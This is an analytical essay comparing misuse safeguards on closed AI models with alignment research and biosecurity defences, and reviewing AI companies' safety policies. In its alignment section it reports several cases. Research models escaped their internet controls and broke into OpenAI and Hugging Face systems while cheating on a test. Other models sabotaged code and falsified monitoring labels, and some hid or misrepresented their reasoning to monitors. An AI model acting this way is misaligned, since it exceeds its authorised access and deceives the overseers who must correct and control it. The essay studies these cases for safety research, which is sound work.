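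His argument has two other weaknesses. It depends on investigators recognising that AI helped with the attack, and in the hacking case Google reported in May, they couldn't tell which model the criminals had used. Also, after a first attack a government could block only later releases, so people would still need protection from the models already in circulation, and those defences take years to build.

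Governments also don't always sustain their response to a disaster. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet within a few years the wastewater monitoring system that the US built in response was running out of money. Alexander may be right that an early campaign against open-weight models isn't worth the political damage. That argument applies less to screening and early detection, which face less opposition and need to be in place before an attack.

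### A third place for the effort to go

If attackers can switch to open-weight models, that is a reason to prefer work that stays useful when they do. Alignment research may qualify, but so do faster patching and DNA screening, which address the harm the safeguards were meant to prevent. Someone who leaves safeguards work because they worry about pandemics should look at these defences first.

Building defences sooner could avert a lot of harm if most attackers switch to open-weight models. Suppose closed models lead by five months, defences take 36 months to finish, and all the harm moves to open-weight models as soon as they catch up. Perfect safeguards at every closed developer would avert five months of harm, while finishing the defences six months earlier would avert six. If only half the harm moved, safeguards would avert the equivalent of about 20 months, far more than six. In either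 case, the choice between working on safeguards and working on defences depends on what one more person could achieve in each.

DNA screening looks promising by that standard. The Institute for Progress counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on it full-time and wants five times as many. In July 2026, Anthropic alone was advertising 32 jobs connected with misuse. Both the Institute for Progress and Monrad and colleagues say nobody works full-time on securing benchtop DNA machines. The writers are recruiting for this field, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but the field would be tiny even if they missed half the people in it.

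Some of the people who work on safeguards could move fairly easily:

| Work on closed models | Similar work outside them |
|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous biology questions | Software that recognises dangerous DNA orders |
| Identity checks on customers | Customer checks at DNA suppliers |
| Investigating suspicious accounts | Linking suspicious orders across suppliers and reporting them |
| Testing models' hacking ability | Finding flaws and getting fixes installed at hospitals and utilities |

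Some people have already done such work without changing employer. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes how Google DeepMind's biosecurity and provenance teams developed a watermark for AI-designed proteins, which could help DNA suppliers assess their orders. A machine learning engineer could do either these jobs or alignment research, but a specialist in pathogens would probably suit these jobs better, because alignment research mostly needs people who can run experiments on models.

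Money is harder to redirect, because a company pays for safeguards partly to protect its own products and reputation. If it cut that budget, it would have little reason to give the savings to DNA suppliers or hospitals. Philanthropists can choose more freely, and AI money already has some links to this field. For example, the Institute for Progress lists Joshua Monrad, a co-founder of Sentinel Bio, as a biosecurity adviser to the OpenAI Foundation.

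These defences also differ greatly in cost. If each of Anthropic's 32 advertised jobs cost $400,000 a year, the total would be $12.8 million, which is about 13% of the proposed national sequencing system's yearly cost but only 0.1% of the increase proposed for BARDA. People and money moved from safeguards could therefore do a lot for screening or for software that small utilities can use, but little for vaccines except through efforts to persuade governments to pay.

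None of this settles the choice for someone who thinks misalignment is by far the larger danger. On Greenblatt's estimates, for example, alignment research would still come first unless one more researcher could add almost nothing to it. DNA screening would stop a dangerous order whether it came from a terrorist or a misaligned AI system, but it would block only one of the ways such a system could cause harm.

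## Whether alignment research still applies when open models exist

Alignment research keeps most of its value when open-weight models exist, because a misaligned system inside a closed company can do harm even if no outsider misuses it. The research helps less when careless or malicious people use open models, and some of it makes a model more useful to a criminal.

### Harm that starts inside a company

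A misuse safeguard loses value when the person it blocks turns to another model. Alignment training doesn't lose value this way, because when a company trains its model not to cheat, no open-weight model starts cheating in its place.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes serious harm that no user had asked for. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face. An internal research model was responsible for most of this. Its agents, separate copies working on different tasks, were looking for ways to cheat on the test.

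OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to a training run that had rewarded the model for cheating in increasingly elaborate ways. The agents also rarely gave up. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 (out of 898 in the test) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but the attack went ahead. This looks like misalignment rather than a mistake, under Google DeepMind's distinction between the two.

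ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their systems, like OpenAI's, had gone rogue. In July, Anthropic published four case studies of misbehaviour by leading models from several developers, including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Case studies like these show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often.

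The strongest models may be the hardest to control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, but OpenAI's own account of July makes their description easier to believe.

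Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models internal. If the companies did, outsiders could misuse those models only by stealing them, so safeguards against misuse by customers would be unnecessary. The risk of misalignment would remain, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Not all of these incidents require more alignment research. OpenAI also responded with better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix some misalignment, since customers don't want a model that cheats. An additional alignment researcher is probably more useful working on problems customers don't notice, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Employees told Mills they fear executives will put profit ahead of safety, so they evidently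 don't expect commercial motives to be enough.

### How much open models could take away

Open-weight models would still make alignment research less valuable if one of them caused a catastrophe that made the closed companies' success irrelevant. The table illustrates this effect with invented numbers. It assumes that alignment research halves a 10% chance of catastrophe from closed companies' systems, and that any risk from open models is independent of this.

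| Situation | Total risk without the research | Total risk with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight models | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Open models add a 20% risk | 28% | 24% | 4 points |
| Aligned closed models also cut that 20% to 18% | 28% | 22.1% | 5.9 points |

In the second row, there is a 20% chance that an open model causes a catastrophe anyway, so the research keeps 80% of its value. In general, if that chance is q, the research keeps 1 − q of its value, so the loss is small unless a catastrophe from open models is likely. In the third row, the research is worth more than it would be without open models, because the closed models it aligns also help defend against open ones.

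This changes the earlier comparison with safeguards only a little. In the example with a six-month lead and 90% switching, safeguards work had to start out 3.1 times as valuable as alignment research to be equally worthwhile. If alignment research keeps only 80% of its value, the figure falls to about 2.5.

### Methods that other developers can use

Alignment research can also make open-weight models safer, because any developer can use a published method and most have a reason to. For example, Z.AI and most of its customers want its coding model to write working software, not to rewrite the tests so that they pass. Misuse safeguards are different because the people they are meant to stop want to remove them.

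Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a method that an open-weight developer could adopt fairly cheaply. Language models learn from a lot of text about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people. The researchers suspected that a model uses this text to form expectations about how AI systems behave, and then acts on them. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. For one version, about 1% of the training text consisted of artificial news stories, research papers and fiction in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

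The researchers then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving a supervisor. The model without the extra documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. After that training, and with an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

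Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the base model's training gave most of the benefit, so developers can apply the method to models they already have. Average scores on ability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

But choosing the better of two written answers is much easier than behaving well through days of work on a hard task. The agents in OpenAI's incident could recognise that an action was unauthorised, but this didn't stop them. Tice and colleagues' model is also tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters.

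Later training may also undo some of the alignment. The model with the extra documents became slightly more misaligned after the assistant training. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the standard safety examples in that training mostly concern misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while their own documents concern deception and power-seeking. If they are right, training a model only to refuse dangerous requests may not address misalignment.

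*The Open-Weight Problem*, an introduction for people who work on policy, suggests that alignment built in this early may be harder to remove from an open model than the usual refusals. That is plausible, but ordinary assistant training is a mild test, because someone determined to remove the alignment would train directly against it.

### Careless users and loss of control

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that protections at companies such as Anthropic don't stop other people from losing control of open models. Training values into an open model doesn't solve the problem, because users can train them out again. Users also don't have to install the companies' monitoring systems.

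How useful alignment research remains when open-weight models exist depends on what their users want. A business that has an open-weight agent handle its invoices loses money if the agent falsifies them, so it has no reason to remove the alignment that the developer built in. It benefits from that alignment without having to think about it. Alignment that comes with the download can therefore protect many careless users, including those who would never set up and run a separate protection, such as a second model that reviews the agent's actions.

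People who want a destructive system can remove a model's alignment through fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If a single escaped system could cause a catastrophe, one person who deliberately removed a model's alignment could matter more than a million users who left it in place.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that nobody can permanently align an open model. But he argues that aligned closed models would be about six months ahead and could warn people and prepare, and he expects defenders to keep the advantage after that. He adds that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it the way a leading company can. In 2016, when OpenAI planned to publish its work, he and others worried that anyone with an advanced model could become a leading developer. Doing so has turned out to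 require enormous computing power, which makes it less likely that a rogue open model could quickly overtake the closed ones.

Alexander's answer assumes that the closed models are aligned, that their lead lasts and that defence is practical, which is doubtful for biology. It also depends on companies recognising warnings. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent had gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, but the company didn't connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, about eight weeks later. A delay that long would use up more than a third of a five-month lead.

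Alexander's view of warnings is a reason to start alignment research early. He expects small disasters to give warning of human misuse, but he thinks a superintelligent system planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, and preparing for that could take years of research. The July incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", doesn't contradict him, because the models involved were far from superintelligent. If newer models are hiding their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, such warnings may become harder to notice.

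### When alignment helps a malicious user

A model that faithfully does what its user wants is more useful to a user who wants to hurt people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI may take power from humanity, but whoever controls an aligned one may use it to do the same. A would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing goals of its own.

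The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued that alignment by definition increases the risk of misuse, since a completely aligned system tries to do whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. If a system is aligned with only some people, such as one company's staff, they can use it against everyone else. But if it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside the group, so alignment doesn't have to increase the risk of misuse.

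Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out someone's plan for doing so. A system that shares only its users' current goals is hard to use for a long scheme, because the users will want to change its instructions along the way. This makes it much harder to misuse than a system that follows their goals as they change, but it becomes misaligned once those goals change.

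Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current techniques make misuse easier, because they work for any goal. Developers use human ratings to teach a model to decline dangerous requests, but someone else can use ratings to teach it to comply. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to make it more honest or less power-seeking, can also make it less honest. Some researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct their goals. This guards against misalignment but also lets a malicious person give the system new goals.

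Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can do almost everything its developer can. The developer may have aligned the model with humanity as a whole, but a user can realign it with his own interests. Aligning a model with a broad enough group is a solution in theory, but it doesn't protect anyone once the weights are public.

The paper also looks for research that reduces one risk without adding to the other. It recommends work on robustness to manipulative prompts and on AI control, along with better governance. Robustness and control are much less useful for open models, because a person with the weights doesn't need to trick the model with a prompt and can run it without the control measures.

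It is hard to say how much this objection counts against alignment research today. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and don't think it is a sufficient reason to give up on alignment. Current models already follow instructions well enough to help run break-ins and scams, so a little more reliability may not add much harm. However, a criminal would still prefer an agent that steals data to one that falsely reports having stolen it. The objection applies most to research that makes models better at following any instruction. Companies fund that work anyway because it improves their products, so someone who wants to reduce risk has little reason to add to it.

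### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

Some research makes open models safer without relying on their users' cooperation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe the experiments behind the finding that filtering training data is more than ten times as effective as safeguards added later. They wanted a model that knew little about biological threats, so they built a two-stage filter. The first stage flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious words and lets the others, more than 90% of the total, through without further checks. A small classifier then decides which flagged documents to remove, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

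The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, on text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, while people can usually undo other defences within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones in unrelated subjects.

A second technique, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, made it harder to bypass the filtering by giving the model a document containing dangerous information. But none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it such documents. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The protection may therefore depend mainly on how hard it is to collect the right text. They also ask whether a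 model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text, which seems more likely as models get better at reasoning.

Mistakes in the filtering are another problem. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that labelling harmful text is expensive at this scale. Larger models also learn more from each example, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach them something dangerous. They propose letting the model learn the material but confining that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

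AE Studio, an American AI company, developed this idea further with Anthropic in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). Their method adds a small module to the network for each dangerous subject. Training on a virology text changes mainly the virology module and often leaves the general part of the network unchanged. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

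They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the resulting model was similarly resistant to malicious fine-tuning. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would have required five runs. When they removed the labels from half the training data, their method isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did.

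The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the removal became more effective with size. But Roland and colleagues measured effectiveness relative to a model of the same size trained on all the data. In absolute terms, the larger models still knew more about the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which any commercial model must do. Anthropic hasn't used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

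In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei called modular training a promising way to make open-weight models safer. It could also make precautions cheaper for developers. A company could keep a model's virology knowledge in a separate module, sell the complete model to vetted laboratories through its own interface, and delete the module before publishing the weights. With ordinary filtering, it would have to give up those customers or train a second model. Modular training, like filtering, would work less well for hacking than for virology.

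Filtering and modular training address misuse, because they change what a model knows but not its goals. They may also limit the damage a misaligned system can do, since a system that knows no virology will find it harder to make a virus. But they probably can't produce lasting alignment. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields has a durable effect, while filtering meant to change simple tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

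The argument for leaving safeguards work applies to safeguards on closed models, not to filtering the training data of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute considers training data selection and audits with full model access the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. An engineer who builds classifiers for a closed company could use much the same skills to build training data filters. These filters help only if open-weight developers adopt them. If they did, closed models would have a longer lead in biology, and safeguards on closed models would become more valuable again.

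### Which alignment research holds up best

| Type of research | Where it still works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing misalignment in the strongest internal systems | At the companies that run them | Companies may keep the methods to themselves |
| Building alignment into a model's early training | In closed models, and in open ones that nobody has retrained | Untested on large models |
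| Testing models for misalignment | On any model | Nobody can recall an open model that fails later |
| Monitoring and restricting AI agents | Wherever someone operates the controls | Careless users won't |
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | In closed models | Users of open models can remove it |
| Making models follow instructions more closely | In any model | Also helps malicious users |

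Alignment research on the strongest internal systems remains the most applicable when open models exist. The 2026 incidents show that the problem is real. It can cause harm without misuse by outsiders, and publishing another model's weights doesn't remove it. Alexander's answer also depends on this work. Researchers who do it should still publish as much as possible, because open-weight developers may have similar systems within months. OpenAI expects open models to soon reach abilities comparable to those in its July incident.

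Research on tests for misalignment applies nearly as well, and open weights even help with it, because researchers outside the companies can examine an open model's internal workings and retrain it, which they usually can't do with a closed one. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release to cover alignment as well as hacking and biology. For open models, such tests should include attempts to retrain the model, but when Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported doing this before release.

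Of the work that companies call alignment, training a model to refuse harmful requests holds up worst when open models exist, because it is really a misuse safeguard. A researcher who moved from classifiers to refusal training would still face the problem that open models pose for such safeguards.

Someone who thinks open models are the most likely source of a takeover should instead rank alignment built into early training first. It is the only type in the table that careless users get without doing anything and that may also be hard to remove. The evidence for it comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, so the most useful next step would be to test it on a large open-weight model that works as an agent, and then try to train the alignment out.

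## How AI companies' safety policies treat rivals without safeguards

The leading developers of closed models publish policies on the protections a dangerous model must have. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both allowed themselves to do less if rivals don't take similar precautions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to meet its strictest requirements regardless of what other companies do, but it still plans to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse.

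### Total risk and added risk

A company can judge a model by all the harm people could do with it, or only by the harm they couldn't already do with existing models. The companies call these absolute and marginal risk. This section calls them total and added risk.

Suppose a closed model without safeguards would cause 100 expected deaths a year if it were the only model of its ability. But an open-weight model can do the same work, and the people responsible for 80 of those deaths would use it if the closed model refused them. The closed model's total risk is 100 deaths a year, and its added risk is 20. A company that accepts at most 50 deaths a year would have to add safeguards if it used total risk, but not if it used added risk.

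The 80% in this example is the share of harm that moves to open-weight models, so the added-risk test turns the argument against safeguards into a rule for releasing models. The test is only as reliable as the estimate of that share, because a company that assumes everyone will switch will always conclude that its model adds no risk.

### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was originally based on total risk. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

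A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy added an exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would then add little risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had therefore accepted the added-risk argument in principle 16 months before it rewrote the policy.

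### The 2026 rewrite

When Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it said that its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to convince others that a model was dangerous, and that governments had been slow to act. It also thought that a company acting alone might be unable to provide some of the protections later models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, a standard that the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

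Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in mid-November, argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on with weak protections, the others would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

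Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the policy no longer seemed to bind Anthropic, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also doubted that robustness against misuse had deserved all the effort it received.

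Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky's reply only partly answers this. The footnote warned careful readers, but it applied only if a rival had passed a threshold without safeguards or was about to. Anthropic removed the general pledge in advance, to prepare for a situation that it said "has not yet arisen". GovAI saw some value in a company being honest about what it can't do alone, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

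### What Anthropic still plans to do alone

In version 3.4 of its safety policy, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. It says it will keep or improve the safeguards it switched on in May 2025 against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. These include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. For models that could replace the few specialists able to design new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use. It also plans to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, which would help whichever model an attacker used.

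Anthropic decided which safety requirements to keep and which only to recommend to the industry according to what one company can achieve. It kept its misuse safeguards because it had found them feasible at a reasonable cost. A company that had fully accepted the argument for moving effort to alignment research would instead have made these safeguards the first to depend on what its rivals do. The requirements Anthropic now only recommends are harder to meet, and include strong evidence that a highly capable model won't cause a catastrophe on its own, which would come largely from alignment research.

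Anthropic's policy contains little about hacking, the area with the best evidence that open-weight models are catching up. Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic uses cyber safeguards, but the policy doesn't commit it to keeping them.

Anthropic can still use the added-risk argument to justify releasing or developing a model. If it does, and the risk across the industry is high, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant total risk, even if that model adds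 little to the risk from other models.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
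| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that matters most here, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. A single open-weight developer could release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. If the developer were close enough to build a highly capable model soon, Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead. The developer would also struggle to make a strong safety case, because it would have to show that users won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, and it can't control what users do with published weights. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", so it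 is unclear whether a rival five months behind would count.

These commitments may already matter. "Highly capable" means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

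Anthropic has since acted more cautiously than its reasoning about rivals might suggest. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that it had also delayed training. The policy allows this, since Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations Appendix A doesn't cover.

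### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it lowers its own requirements for that kind of ability. It may then do so only if:

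- the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to support this claim.

The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it would stop two closed companies from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. It limits OpenAI little when the other developer publishes its weights, because almost any protection on a closed model is better than safeguards that users can remove. The main limit is then the condition on overall risk, and whether OpenAI meets it depends on its own estimate of how many misusers would switch models.

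OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this section. When its internal safety advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that the text as a whole doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular protection.

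Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some protections lose much of their value to society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own use of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't set out conditions for reducing its safeguards.

OpenAI's text may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework as its Astra model approached the Critical level for hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and would need stronger safeguards. Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 days earlier. GLM-5.3 was probably not as good at hacking as Astra, so the announcement doesn't show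 what OpenAI would do if an open-weight model matched its own.

### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI had already used the added-risk test in August 2025, when it decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers first fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged below the High level.

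The researchers also compared the altered model with existing open-weight models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. They found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. Both results contributed to the decision to publish.

OpenAI's own threshold already allowed it to approve the model, and the added-risk test supported that decision. But the test compares a model with other open-weight models, so it can't show how dangerous those other models are. Reflection AI's later trial of its Beam model had the same limit.

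### When every developer points to the others

The added-risk test can give each company a correct answer and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five companies have equally capable closed models, no open-weight model is comparable, and misusers whom one company blocks mostly go to another. The numbers below are invented:

| Models without safeguards | Expected deaths a year | Added by the last model |
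|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 |
| 4 | 97 | 2 |
| 5 | 98 | 1 |

If none of the five companies has safeguards, each can truthfully say that adding them would avert only one death a year, even though adding them at all five would avert 98.

A company's influence on its rivals can change this calculation. A 10% chance that one company's safeguards would lead the other four to add theirs would raise the expected number of deaths averted from one to about 11. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such influence a "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals usually become much more interested in that practice. Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies have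 added classifiers for biological weapons. This evidence comes from Anthropic, whose strategy it supports, and influence can also work in the other direction, as GovAI fears.

A company can more easily justify weaker safeguards by citing its rivals when those rivals have published their weights. A closed rival could still add safeguards, so the harm its model does is avoidable, but nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic defines its added-risk argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which describes published weights much better than a closed competitor's model. A company that applied this definition strictly would not count a closed rival's missing safeguards as a reason to weaken its own.

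Even with open-weight models, risk can build up through many small steps. If each new release adds 5% to the harm that existing models make possible, and developers compare it only with the models already available, every release will look acceptable. After 15 releases, the possible harm will have doubled. Comparing every release with the same baseline avoids this problem. For example, in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with what people could do using the best AI of 2023.

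### Lower requirements and where the effort goes

These texts govern which protections a model needs, not how many people work on each problem. A company that lowered a requirement could spend the savings on its products, so none of the texts by itself shows that effort is moving from misuse safeguards to alignment research.

OpenAI's framework lists separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, but its marginal-risk section would let OpenAI lower either kind under the same conditions. A rival's open-weight model is a much better reason to lower safeguards against malicious users than to lower those against misaligned models.

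Anthropic has continued to work on preventing misuse. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's bounty programme at getting past the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Automation might free some safeguards staff for other work, but Anthropic said it hoped to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers. Those attackers could switch to an open-weight model more easily than other misusers could.
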